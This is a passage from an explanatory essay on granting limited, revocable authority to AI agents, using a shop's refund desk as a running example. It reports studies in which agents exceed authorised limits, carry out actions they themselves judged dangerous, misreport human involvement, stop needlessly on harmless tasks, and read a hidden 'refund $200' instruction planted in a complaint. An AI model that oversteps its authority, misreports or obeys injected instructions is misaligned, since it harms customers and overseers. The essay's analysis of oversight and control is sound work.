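Grading classes of action one at a time can also miss their combined effects. Changing the bank details on a customer's account and then issuing an ordinary refund can send the money to a thief, though each action looks harmless by itself. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026), which grades the severity of agents' actions, reserves its highest level for sequences of completed actions that grow more severe, such as copying data out of a system and then deleting it. Hsu and colleagues raise a similar concern about teams of agents. One agent may retrieve data, another prepare a transaction and a third submit it, so the team makes a payment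 that no single member could have made. A manager therefore has to grade both the individual actions and the combinations that the permissions allow.

### When review is worth its cost

Reviewing an action saves money only if the action is wrong and the reviewer notices. Review therefore pays when

error probability × catch rate × loss > cost of review

At the refund desk, review saves money only when an error would lose more than $100, because 0.04 × 0.5 × loss must exceed the $2 cost of a review. The average claim is only $80. If a wrong decision loses that full amount, each review prevents an expected loss of $1.60, and the shop spends $2,000 a day on reviews to save $1,600.

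The threshold depends heavily on how many errors reviewers catch, and even more on how many they introduce. It would fall to about $56 if they caught 90% of errors and rise to $200 if they caught a quarter. If they caught half but also overturned 2% of correct recommendations, it would rise to $2,500, assuming both kinds of error cost the same.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves an equivalent rule for software that reads financial documents. Under this rule, no single confidence threshold suits every case. With the refund desk's figures, a person should review an $80 claim if its chance of being wrong is above 5%, and an $800 claim if the chance is above 0.5%. A common setting, sending anything below 95% confidence to a person, would be right for the $80 claim but far too lax for the $800 claim. The software's stated confidence also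 has to be accurate for the whole decision, because a program can correctly estimate how often it misreads individual words and still misjudge how often it gets a whole document wrong.

A quick check is sometimes worthwhile when a full review is not. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI reviewers checked AI-written drafts in 540 separate sessions. The instructions set the time for each lookup at 3 minutes and the time lost to each missed error at 10 hours. Checking everything took nine lookups, which was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error. Almost every reviewer checked either everything or nothing. But a single lookup caught 32% of the planted errors, about twice as many as a random lookup would have, so one lookup was worthwhile at any error rate above about 1.6%. People may be worse at guessing where to look, but if a glance at the order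 history costs 25 cents and catches a tenth of the errors, it is still worth having on an $80 claim.

### Where expected cost fails

The review rule compares averages, which is reasonable for $80 refunds because the shop can survive many losses while gains and losses even out. The rule is dangerous when one rare loss could bankrupt the shop. Suppose one action in a million costs the shop $1 million, enough to bankrupt it. The expected loss is $1 per action, so under the rule the shop would not pay even a perfect reviewer $2 per action. But at 1,000 actions a day, the shop has about a 31% chance of going bankrupt within a year.

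The shop could not check the one-in-a-million figure either. By the rule of three, it would need about 3 million cases without such an error, or more than eight years of claims. For some irreversible losses, such as a patient's death, there is also no agreed monetary value to put into the formula.

Hard limits, such as a payment system that rejects every refund above $200, avoid these problems because they work whatever the probability is. For actions with no acceptable error rate, the equivalent is prohibition, meaning the software has no means of performing them. Hsu and colleagues propose that every deployed agent have a list of prohibited classes of action as well as a list of permitted ones. They also set "floors", pass-or-fail conditions that must be met however good average performance is. Cuneo, Chun and Khanna (2026), in *AI-GRACE*, recommend enforcing important prohibitions, where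 feasible, by a means that does not depend on how the agent interprets them.

Small actions cause the opposite problem, since each is too small to be worth reviewing, but together they can cost a lot. If the shop stops reviewing claims below $100, fraudsters may find out and submit 500 claims for $99 each, which could take $49,500 in a day. The 4% error rate would no longer apply, because the shop measured it when people checked every claim. Capping each payment would not help much, because a thousand payments of $200 come to $200,000. The shop also needs limits on the total paid, for example per hour, per customer and per product.

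Errors can also breed further errors. If the software treats earlier payouts as evidence that a kettle model is faulty, one wrong payment makes the next more likely. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives a formula for this, where *a* is the share of actions that nobody reviews:

cost per action = *c*(1 − *a*) + *ha*(1 + *βa*)

Here *c* is the cost of a review, *h* is the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and *β* measures how strongly errors spread. The formula assumes that review prevents all the harm. If errors do not spread, *β* is zero and the best policy is to review every action when *h* is greater than *c* and none when *h* is smaller. If errors spread and *h* is smaller than *c*, the best share of actions to leave unreviewed is (*c* − *h*) ÷ (2*βh*), up to 100%.

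In the worked examples, this comes to 78% when the harm is a third of the cost of review and 8% when it is four fifths. The simple rule would have left everything unreviewed in both cases. These percentages depend on assumed values for how errors spread, which an organisation would find hard to measure, so the formula is more useful as an argument for caution than for setting a quota.

### Who does the grading

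People can quickly grade four refund actions, but agents that write code or browse the web take too many kinds of action for that. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, February 2026) used Claude, the company's own AI model, to assess 998,481 tool calls, which are single requests by an agent to use a piece of software. Claude classified 0.8% of the calls as irreversible, such as an email to a customer. It classified 80% as coming from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% as having a human involved in some way.

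These figures are reassuring about the typical call but not necessarily about the typical task. An agent that makes 124 harmless calls and then sends one disastrous email would also have only 0.8% irreversible calls. Anthropic could not reconstruct the sequences the calls belonged to, so it had to assess each call in isolation. Some of the actions may have been simulations, and nearly half came from software engineering, where work is comparatively easy to test. The figure for human involvement is an upper bound, because manual checks showed that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Even so, involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones, where supervision probably matters more.

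*SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) provides strong evidence against relying on each agent to grade its own actions as it works and ask for help when something looks risky. The researchers built 600 office tasks in which no single screen shows anything dangerous. In one, a colleague asks the agent to book a spa session for a woman named Mei. One page gives the hot tub's temperature as 40 °C, and another records that Mei is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. An agent that connects the two facts should stop, ask, or book something safer.

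General-purpose agents built on models such as DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi carried out the harmful action in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs, depending on the model and its settings. When the user's instruction stated the danger in one sentence, the range fell to between 1.1% and 22.0%. Zhou and colleagues then showed some of these models the same pages and asked whether to proceed. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, the models answered "stop" for 90% to 97% of the harmful tasks. Yet when acting, they carried out the harmful action in 18% to 51% of those tasks, and in 81% to 89% of these cases the same model had answered "stop" when asked. In one run, the agent wrote that an MRI scan was dangerous for a patient with a pacemaker and then confirmed the scan.

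Asking the agent to reconsider just before the final click reduced harmful confirmations by only 5 to 12 percentage points. In another test, closer to the refund desk, Zhou and colleagues replaced the safety facts with spending limits and similar restrictions that appeared only on screen. An agent using DeepSeek violated them in every run without reasoning and in 92.6% of runs with it. Even when the user stated the limit directly, the agent violated it in 61.0% of runs without reasoning and 38.5% with it. A shop that writes "never refund more than $200" in the software's instructions therefore still needs a payment system that enforces the limit.

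The proprietary models did much better. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 Sol caused harm in at most 3.6% of runs, though for three of the five configurations this was partly because they failed to finish between a third and three quarters of the harmless tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 took no harmful actions and completed 78.4% of the harmless tasks, but it stopped unnecessarily on 20.9%. At that rate, the refund desk would face about 200 needless interruptions a day. The tasks were artificial, and each configuration tried each version once, so the exact rates may not carry over to real offices. But the gap between judging and acting is large enough that an agent's own assessment should be used only to add checks. If the software flags an $80 claim as doubtful, a person should look at it, but an $800 claim should go to a person even if the software rates it as safe.

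### Decisions to keep whatever the accuracy

The discussion so far assumes that people can hand over an action once its risk is low enough, but some authors think people should keep certain decisions even if a machine would make them more accurately. Ghanem's list of such decisions includes changing what a system is for or what it may do, accepting the risk that remains, replacing a model, disabling a safeguard and closing an incident investigation.

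Ghanem gives three reasons. First, the people a system serves are the ones entitled to decide what it should do. Second, current law and governance rules hold people or organisations responsible, although he concedes that a country could choose otherwise. Third, if an attacker has corrupted the models, every check that runs on them may fail too, so someone must be able to stop the system from outside. None of these reasons requires a person to approve individual refunds. They do make a strong case for people controlling the system's own limits, because a payment ceiling does not constrain software that can raise it.

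Decisions about individual people are more contested. The legal scholars Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that such decisions involve moral and emotional considerations that algorithms are not ready to weigh and may never be. They add that automation favours whatever is easy to quantify, which changes the nature of the decision. For example, a refund form that records only the purchase date and the fault leaves out that a customer missed the deadline because she was in hospital.

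The main reply is that people deserve a better decision, whether a person or a machine makes it. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) presents the legal scholar Aziz Huq's version of this argument. He sees no reason to prefer human errors to machine errors unless the machine's are harder to correct. Where machines do badly, he would try to improve them before replacing them with people. He accepts that machines may be unable to make some decisions as well as humans.

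In *Hardwiring Hercules?*, Cox (2026) doubts that people have an advantage over opaque machines in explaining their decisions, which is a popular argument for leaving decisions to people. But Cox also finds fault with the "better decision" reply, because automation usually requires someone to settle in advance questions of value that, Cox argues, it would be rational to leave open. The refund desk has this problem. Its software applies the shop's rules correctly 96% of the time, but no accuracy figure can show whether a strict deadline is fair to someone in hospital.

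Managers could revise the rules every few months without deciding each claim. That seems right for most claims, but managers will only learn that a rule is unfair if somebody sees the cases it handles badly. The argument for human decisions therefore supports sending unusual cases to a person more than it supports keeping every decision human. That person would need to decide the case rather than just approve the machine's refusal, because Solove and Matsumi themselves note that people often perform badly when reviewing an algorithm's output.

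In a small interview study on allocating donated kidneys, *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), most participants wanted a human to make the final decision, although many recognised the flaws in human judgement and hoped AI would reduce them. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI. Each respondent considered nine of 45 everyday and work tasks and said how much of each task they would want an AI system to do if it could do the whole task. They chose "the entire amount" in 15.0% of answers and "none" in 16.0%. For mental health and emotional support, they chose "none" in 31.8% of answers.

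Fear of mistakes was probably part of the reason, since trust in the AI predicted willingness to delegate more strongly than anything else in the analysis. But people who worried that automation would make their lives less fulfilling also wanted less of it, even after Wheeler and colleagues adjusted for trust, and better accuracy would not remove that worry. Some respondents wanted the agent to do the work but ask before committing them to anything, for example to find an appointment but not confirm it. However, only 8.8% of the usable written answers contained an explicit request for this kind of control, and Wheeler and colleagues asked only people who wanted at least some automation.

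The survey is weaker evidence about systems like the refund desk. Its respondents were choosing what to delegate for themselves, and they could presumably take a task back if they disliked the result. A customer whose claim the software refuses did not choose to delegate anything.

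## Granting authority that is limited and can be withdrawn

Suppose the shop decides that its software may pay refunds of up to $200 but may not close accounts. These limits have no effect unless something enforces them. If the software logs in with the password of a clerk who can close accounts, the software can close them too.

### Why permission has to sit outside the model

A system's capability is what it has the technical means to do, and its authority is what it has the right to do. Bucci and Lu warn that without explicit controls, software acts up to the limit of what it can do (*Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, a standards group). Software also has no fear of losing a job. That fear, along with professional duty and supervision, holds back employees who could do more than they should, as Shajari (2026)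 explains in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, so companies can often give them too much access without serious consequences.

Telling the model its limits is not enough. Many of the agents that Zhou and colleagues tested broke spending limits even when the user had stated them. More generally, *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) found that agents exceeded what the user had authorised in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, sometimes without completing the task. More reasoning did not reliably help, since none of 12 comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons. Agents also overstepped about as often when doing so caused direct harm as when it did not. These rates come from a benchmark, and a refund desk's could be quite different, but they are far too high for a shop to rely on the model to stay within its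 limits.

*Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (Seck, 2026) compares a system that cannot act until the required review has taken place with two ordinary agent designs, using 11 appeals over whether a patient's treatment should be authorised. Each ordinary design made five or six wrong decisions that would have taken effect without alerting anyone, while Seck's system made none. However, 11 cases is a very small sample, and a system that sent every case to a person would also have made no such errors.

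### The authority envelope as a formula

Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, give the authority envelope a formal definition, under the name "delegation envelope". They treat an action as more than its wording. It includes who acts, on what, through which tool and when, so the same message may be acceptable as a draft and forbidden as an email. An action *a* belongs to the envelope *D* only if four conditions, or predicates, all hold:

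*D* = { *a* : σ(*a*) and ε(*a*) and π(*a*) and ι(*a*) }

- **σ, the semantic predicate:** the action is what the request really calls for. A customer who writes "please sort out my order" may want a replacement rather than a refund.
- **ε, the evidentiary predicate:** the action rests on evidence that the shop accepts and that is recent enough.
- **π, the procedural predicate:** the software has followed the approved steps and used the approved tools.
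- **ι, the institutional predicate:** the software's role permits the action, or the right person has approved it.

Software can therefore get the right answer and still fall outside the envelope of what it may do alone. If it works out a refund from last year's returns policy, it fails the evidence requirement even if the amount is right. In Armesto and Kolb's example, software rebooks a business trip after a meeting moves. It may reserve a fare without approval only if the trip is domestic, the cabin stays the same, the extra cost is no more than $200, and the flight data is less than 15 minutes old. Even within those limits, it needs approval to buy the ticket.

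Software often cannot be sure that all four predicates hold, especially when it has to interpret a customer's message. A second version of the definition therefore uses probability:

*D* = { *a* : Pr[σ(*a*) and ε(*a*) and π(*a*) and ι(*a*)] ≥ α(*R*(*a*)) }

Here *R*(*a*) is the severity of the action and α is the confidence it requires, which never falls as severity rises. Armesto and Kolb leave the choice of α to the organisation. The refund desk could reuse its rule for when review is worth the cost, treating a failed predicate as an error. If a review costs $2 and catches half of errors, the required confidence is 1 − 4 ÷ (the amount in dollars), so an $80 refund requires 95% and a $140 refund about 97.1%. Suppose the software assigns 99% confidence to each of the four predicates, and they are independent. Its confidence that all four hold is then 0.99⁴, about 96.1%, so it may pay the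 $80 refund but must pass the $140 one to a person.

Since the software's confidence may be unreliable, the shop should check as many conditions as it can by exact lookup, such as the amount, the order number and the card, and estimate only those that need interpretation. To test the estimated conditions, Armesto and Kolb usefully suggest rewording a request without changing its meaning to see whether the set of permitted actions changes.

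The paper also shows that making every predicate stricter can only shrink the envelope of authorised actions, provided the revision adds no new action, role or tool. A manager who lowers the refund ceiling but also lets the software issue store credit has not necessarily made it safer. The framework is conceptual and is not supported by experiments. "Authorised" means only that an action fits the organisation's policy.

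### One refund of $140

A customer reports that a $140 coffee machine never arrived. The software may pay up to $200 for a lost parcel, so it can pay the full $140 if the carrier's record confirms the loss. Every condition here can be looked up, so no estimate of confidence is needed. The steps below mostly follow the gate that Fatmi built.

1. *Proposal.* The software proposes a refund. The gate puts the proposal into a standard form that lists the actor, the operation, the order, the amount and the card, and discards the software's explanation. It then calculates a hash, a short code that serves as a fingerprint because any change to the details produces a different one.
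2. *Identity check.* The gate confirms which software is asking and for whom it acts. This alone grants nothing.
3. *Policy check.* The gate compares the request with the shop's rules, the carrier's record and the running total of refunds. It answers "permit", "defer" or "deny".
4. *Fresh authority.* If the answer is "permit", the gate issues a signed permit for this refund alone. The permit contains the fingerprint, the version of the rules and an expiry time.
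5. *Execution.* The payment system checks the permit against the payment and sends $140. The software never holds a general password for the shop's account.
6. *Record.* The gate stores the request, the rules and the decision together. Cuneo and colleagues recommend also distinguishing what the software attempted from what actually took effect, and not relying on its own account of this.

If the answer is "defer", the refund waits for more information or for a person's approval. If a person approves it, the gate adds the approval to the facts of the case and runs the policy check again before the refund can go out. An approval given at nine o'clock therefore cannot override a spending limit that the desk reached at ten.

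*The amount changes.* Suppose the software raises the request to $190 after receiving its permit. The new amount is still below the ceiling, but the payment system rejects it because the fingerprint no longer matches. The software has to submit the $190 refund as a new request. Without this safeguard, it could get a small refund authorised and then send a larger one.

*The authority expires or shrinks.* A permit that lasts ten minutes will have expired if the payment waits in a queue for an hour. But the rules can also change while a permit is still valid. Shajari therefore gives the system's current authority a version number, which goes up whenever that authority changes. Suppose the gate issues the permit at 11:59 under version 41, and at noon a manager lowers the ceiling to $100, which creates version 42. When the payment reaches the front of the queue at 12:05, the payment system rejects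 it because the permit has the old version number, even though the permit has four minutes left.

*The evidence is missing.* If the carrier's tracking service is down, the gate cannot confirm the loss, so it defers or denies the refund. Bucci and Lu want the same response when the authorisation service fails. This protects the shop's money, but honest customers have to wait, and an attacker can try to trigger such refusals to disrupt the shop. Shajari recognises a similar attack, in which false warnings repeatedly make a system lose authority, but has not tested a defence.

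### Limits on amount, rate, recipient and duration

A complete envelope for the refund desk needs several limits, because each leaves gaps that another has to cover.

| Limit | Setting at the refund desk | What it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | $200 per refund | A misplaced decimal point that turns $80 into $8,000 |
| Rate | $6,500 in refunds per hour | A flood of small payments |
| Recipient | Only the card that paid for the order | A refund to a thief who has changed the bank details |
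| Duration | Ten minutes for a permit, 90 days for the whole grant | Use of old permits, and authority that everyone has forgotten |

What happens when the software reaches a limit matters as much as the limit itself. Suppose the software normally pays 70% of the $8,000 claimed each hour, or $5,600, and a fault makes it pay every claim. Without an hourly limit, it would wrongly pay $24,000 over a ten-hour day. If it has a $6,500 limit that resets every hour, it reaches the limit after about 49 minutes and resumes paying when the next hour begins, so the shop still loses $19,500 over the day. If reaching the limit instead suspends the software's authority until a person renews it, the loss stops at $1,950.

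### Taking authority back

Managers can withdraw an agent's authority by hand, or the system can do it automatically. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, propose automatic withdrawal when an agent's record of reliability suddenly worsens or monitoring software flags suspicious behaviour. They would let agents hold standing permissions for routine, reversible work, but grant permission for high-stakes work only when a task needs it and withdraw it when the task ends.

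Withdrawal only works if it reaches whatever carries out the action in time. Bucci and Lu note that a manager may revoke authority at the very moment a payment goes out, and no design can remove this race entirely. How often it matters depends on where the last check takes place. According to Shajari, a check made when a request arrives cannot catch a revocation made while the request waits an hour in a queue. A second check just before the shop contacts the bank leaves only a brief gap. To close that gap, the check and the payment must happen as one indivisible step, which usually requires the bank's cooperation. Once the bank has irrevocably accepted the payment, revocation can only stop later payments.

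### Passing authority on

Agents increasingly hand parts of a task to other agents. The refund agent might ask one helper to read customers' emails and another to query the carrier. An agent must not pass on more authority than it holds and should usually pass on much less, which security engineers call attenuation.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest granting limited, revocable authority through digital tokens, with each agent in a chain able to add restrictions. Their example is a token that only allows an agent to read one folder of a company's files. This limits the damage if an outsider tricks an agent into misusing its credentials. If a customer hides the instruction "refund $200" in a complaint, a helper that can only read email cannot issue the refund, although it might still pass the instruction on. Bucci and Lu point out that where systems cannot issue narrower permissions, people may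 share passwords instead, and then nobody can tell who did what.

The rule also has a loophole when limits are cumulative. An agent that may pay $6,500 an hour could give the same limit to each of three helpers. No helper would hold more authority than the agent, but together they could pay $19,500 an hour. Payments by the agent and its helpers therefore need to count toward a single shared limit. Revoking the agent's authority must also end its helpers' authority, or they could go on paying.

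In a long chain of delegation, the person who gave the original instruction may not know which agents are now acting on it. Tomašev and colleagues propose fixed points at which an agent must either accept liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask a person for new authority. Whether software can bear liability is a legal question, but a shop can require an agent to stop and ask regardless of how that question is settled.

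### Three designs and what they have been tested on

Fatmi's gate determines whether one exact action may happen now. He tested it with simulated tools on a single computer. He tried 10,000 times to call a tool without going through the gate, 10,000 times to reuse a permit for a different action, and 50,000 times to act under outdated rules. All of these attempts failed. He also sent a million duplicates of one request through 64 parallel processes, and the request was never executed more than once. When he made the gate time out or triggered its emergency stop, it denied or deferred all 200 requests.

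Fatmi also reports a figure that fits awkwardly with these results. In normal running, 99.93% of attempts avoided ending in an action without a valid permit, so 0.07% apparently did not. He attributes the gap to faults and malformed requests that the test introduced on purpose. If it instead reflected real unauthorised actions, the refund desk would make about five unauthorised payments a week. An independent test could settle this, ideally with a real payment system, since a gate can't stop payments made by a route it doesn't cover.

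Shajari's continuous authorisation addresses the earlier question of how much authority a system should have. People set a ceiling, and the system's authority rises or falls below it according to the current evidence. Evidence can remain valid but no longer apply. If the shop tested its software on kettles and toasters and then started selling phones, the software would lose authority over phone claims until someone tested it on them.

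Shajari tested the idea in a prototype for trading shares, with a simulated broker. The software and its credentials stayed the same, but the market moved into conditions in which the software had not been evaluated. The software's maximum order then fell from $10,000 to $1,000, and it could only propose practice trades. When the market returned to normal, the software regained its authority. In another test, an order authorised before such a cut never reached the broker. An irrelevant change to the colours of a dashboard did not affect the software's authority.

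The prototype also shows that evidence alone does not determine how much authority to grant, so somebody still has to choose a policy. Given identical evidence, a cautious policy allowed orders of up to $1,000 and no live trading, while a more tolerant one allowed live orders of up to $5,000. Shajari wrote both the system and the tests, which check that the system behaves as intended but not whether its decisions would be good in practice. The design also reacts only to observed changes. If nobody records that the shop now sells phones, the software keeps its old authority.

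*Intelligent AI Delegation* covers the most ground but has the least evidence, because it is a proposal with no experiment. Tomašev and colleagues want the parties to agree in advance on the task, the limits, the monitoring and how to verify the result. If nobody can verify a task, the agent assigning it must divide it into smaller tasks that somebody can verify. For example, "Resolve this complaint" is too vague to verify, but a second program can check whether the software read the right tracking record and calculated the right amount. Contracts could withhold payment until the result is verified, and agents with good records could receive more freedom. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could build a good record by accepting only easy tasks.

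| Design | What it settles | Evidence so far | Main gap in the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatmi: execution gate | Whether this exact action may happen now | Simulated requests on one computer | Use with real payments |
| Shajari: continuous authorisation | How much authority current evidence justifies | Scenario tests in one trading prototype | Delegation between agents, and a real broker |
| Tomašev and colleagues: contracts | Who does a task, on what terms, and how to verify it | None | Everything, including whether the cost is acceptable |

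The three could work together, with the evidence setting the limit, the gate enforcing it, and contracts governing work passed to other companies' agents. A single shop can start with the gate, because without it nothing enforces the limits the other two produce. It probably doesn't need contracts for $80 refunds. Tomašev and colleagues themselves expect that negotiation and verification could cost more than a small, routine task is worth.

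### What rules written in advance miss

All three designs require someone to decide beforehand what to permit. Bucci and Lu doubt that this is fully possible for agents built on language models, because these agents choose how to do a task while doing it. Unclear cases are another difficulty, since a human employee can ask what a rule was for, while software acts as far as the rules allow.

When something unforeseen happens, a gate fails safely only if the event breaks a condition that somebody wrote down. If the customer with the missing coffee machine has since closed the card she paid with, the recipient limit blocks her refund. A clerk can sort this out in a few minutes, so the shop loses only a little time, though the delay may annoy her. But if a fault at the carrier marks 500 delivered parcels as lost, every resulting claim has the right evidence, amount and card, and the gate permits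 all the refunds.

A series of permitted actions can also add up to a forbidden one. Suppose the software may send a replacement for a lost parcel, offer $40 in store credit as an apology, and refund the price. Each is reasonable alone, but a customer who receives all three gets $320 in value for a $140 coffee machine. Armesto and Kolb prove that checking each step is not enough, and they add a condition *G* on the whole sequence:

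*D\** = { (*a*₁, …, *a*ₖ) : every *a*ⱼ is in *D*, and *G*(*a*₁, …, *a*ₖ) holds }

*G* might cap the total compensation per order, or prevent the same system from both preparing and approving a payment. To apply *G*, the gate needs a record of earlier actions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes recording the history of all the material that went into each thing an agent produces. Fatmi's gate can enforce running totals, but someone still has to anticipate which combinations of actions are dangerous, and research on their combined consequences is at an early stage.

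*Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) reports that an agent running on an openly available model broke an overall rule about consent through individually permitted actions in 22 of 60 runs. It also identifies rules that nobody can check from the record of a single run. For example, the shop might forbid its software to let a customer's neighbourhood influence refunds. The record of one refused claim, however detailed, cannot show whether the software broke this rule. The shop would have to submit the same claim with a different address and compare the answers.

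## Settling who answers for what the system does

When clerks decided every claim at the refund desk, a customer who was wrongly refused could ask who had made the decision. Once the software refuses claims on its own, there may be nobody to name. A manager set the limits weeks ago, a shift leader watches a dashboard, and an outside company built the model, but none of them saw the claim. Human control still requires an identifiable person to answer for what the system does, so the shop has to decide who that is before it gives the software any authority.

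"Nobody decided this" is a poor defence for an organisation that uses an AI system. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Dutch tax authority used a scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The authority argued that no human had personally decided to discriminate and that the fault lay in a poorly understood model. The Dutch data protection regulator rejected the argument, because an organisation that deploys such a system and uses its output takes on responsibility for it. This does not settle who inside the organisation should answer for the system, or how much of the blame belongs to the supplier.

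### What each person must know and be able to do

Reed and colleagues adopt a principle from the legal scholars Fraser and Suzor, who argue that a responsible party needs knowledge and the ability to control at the same time. The tracing condition already requires understanding, and this principle adds the ability to control. The table applies the principle to the refund desk.

| Who | Must know | Must be able to | Can fairly answer for |
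|---|---|---|---|
| The manager who sets the envelope | The software's raw accuracy and the harm an error can do | Refuse, narrow or withdraw its authority | Limits too wide for the evidence |
| The shift leader who supervises | What the software is doing now and how it usually fails | Overturn a result or suspend the software, with time to do so | Warnings they saw and could have acted on |
| The shop that deploys it | Whom the software affects, and whether supervision catches errors | Pay for staff and tests, compensate customers, stop using the software | The overall result, including badly designed jobs |
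| The supplier | The model's known weaknesses and what each update changes | Fix weaknesses or disclose them | Defects it concealed or should have found |

One company rarely has all these kinds of knowledge. The supplier knows how its model tends to fail but not how the shop will use it, while the shop knows its own use but not the model's weaknesses. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why warnings don't reach the user: suppliers keep information confidential, they may be unaware of a risk, or the risk may arise only when several companies' products are combined. For example, the shop's order system might write 3 April as 03/04, which the model reads as 4 March. Both products work as designed, but the software dates the customer's kettle purchase a month too early and refuses her claim as too late.

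Reed and colleagues would keep the user primarily responsible but give suppliers a share that reflects their contribution to the risk and their ability to prevent it. Contracts can give suppliers some of that responsibility. Britain's financial regulator requires firms to ensure that any supplier they outsource work to discloses developments that could materially affect the service, cooperates with the regulator and allows access to data and premises. A shop could at least demand notice of every model update. But Reed and colleagues expect suppliers to resist promising much about agents whose behaviour is hard to predict, and a shop will have less bargaining power than a bank.

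### How a person without power gets the blame

Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 American workers who regularly used AI or automated systems in healthcare, finance and management. The five finance workers used software that approved or refused loans, and they had to explain its decisions to customers. One said, "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me." Another had no explanation for two friends in very similar situations when the system approved one and refused the other. Two branch managers described bankruptcies that followed a natural disaster or a medical insurance problem, and they thought the system had missed these circumstances. They had few ways to add the missing facts or change the result.

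Lee and colleagues use the term accountability-authority asymmetry for cases where workers remain accountable for outcomes after the authority to decide them has moved to the software. This can happen without anyone planning it, because an organisation places the software where it saves the most time and the worker's new role emerges afterwards. The worker at the desk is still the person customers complain to and the easiest one to name on a form.

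Formal power to override may not be enough either. A recruiting director told Lee and colleagues that once the AI had made a recommendation, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending." A worker then has good reason to go along with doubtful advice, because they can partly blame the software if it turns out badly but would bear the blame for a failed override alone.

Sixteen interviews can show that this arrangement exists but not how common it is. The finance workers also described having to explain decisions, which is milder than being disciplined for them. Still, someone at the refund desk could easily be disciplined. Suppose the shop names its shift leader as "accountable for refunds" but shows her only totals and lets nobody below head office reverse a refusal. If she could not have acted differently that day with what she knew, the fault lies with whoever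 designed her job. Lee and colleagues suggest asking before deployment where the AI will fit in the chain of decisions, who will be accountable, and what the workers will need as a result.

### When a score is already a decision

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* distinguishes between prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. European law does not always do so. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, is authorised by EU or national law with suitable safeguards, or is based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least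 let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) narrowed the exemption that the word "solely" seems to give any system whose recommendations need a person's approval. It did so in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay loans. A lender refused a woman, identified as OQ, a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the company what data it held. It told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

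The CJEU held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that too low a score led to refusal in almost all cases. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, OQ would be left without an explanation of the score's logic. SCHUFA would not owe her one because it had decided nothing, and the lender generally would not have the information to give her one. The American bank staff whom Lee and colleagues interviewed worked in much the same situation.

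A company can therefore count as the decision-maker in law even if it believes it is only giving advice. If the refund desk bought fraud scores from an outside firm and refused nearly everyone with a bad score, the firm might be the decision-maker, even though a clerk issued each refusal. The judgment sets no percentage at which reliance becomes strong, and it concerned a score passed from one company to another. It is less clear how far its reasoning applies to a shop's own clerks reviewing the output of the shop's own software.

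Article 22 may also change. The European Commission has proposed amendments that would move away from the general ban and make automated decisions easier, according to AK Europa (2026), a body representing workers' interests. In March, the digital rights group EDRi reported that a compromise text among member states appeared to have dropped the changes to Article 22's structure (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). On 21 October, the member states announced an agreed negotiating position on the wider package (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), which now goes into negotiations between the EU institutions (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The existing article applies until a new law takes effect.

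### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act regulates oversight more directly, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Under the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, suppliers must build these systems so that the people assigned to oversee them can, as appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
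- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

These requirements cover systems that advise as well as systems that act, and the point on automation bias specifically mentions systems that provide recommendations for decisions made by people. For remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, Article 14 also bars the deploying organisation from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The law allows exceptions to this rule in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

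Organisations that use high-risk systems have duties of their own under Article 26. According to Reed and colleagues, they must follow the supplier's instructions, provide competent oversight, ensure the quality of input data, monitor the system and keep logs, and suspend the system if risks emerge.

None of this applies yet. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems were due on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. For AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates, the date is now 2 August 2028. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms both dates. A system already in service by the relevant date is covered only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply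 by 2 August 2030 regardless. Giving an existing advisory system the power to act might therefore bring it under the rules, depending on whether that counts as a significant change in design.

The refund desk is probably outside these rules. The stand-alone uses that the National Law Review mentions include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, none of which resembles deciding on refunds. The shop can still use Article 14 as a checklist.

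### Where acting does change the rules

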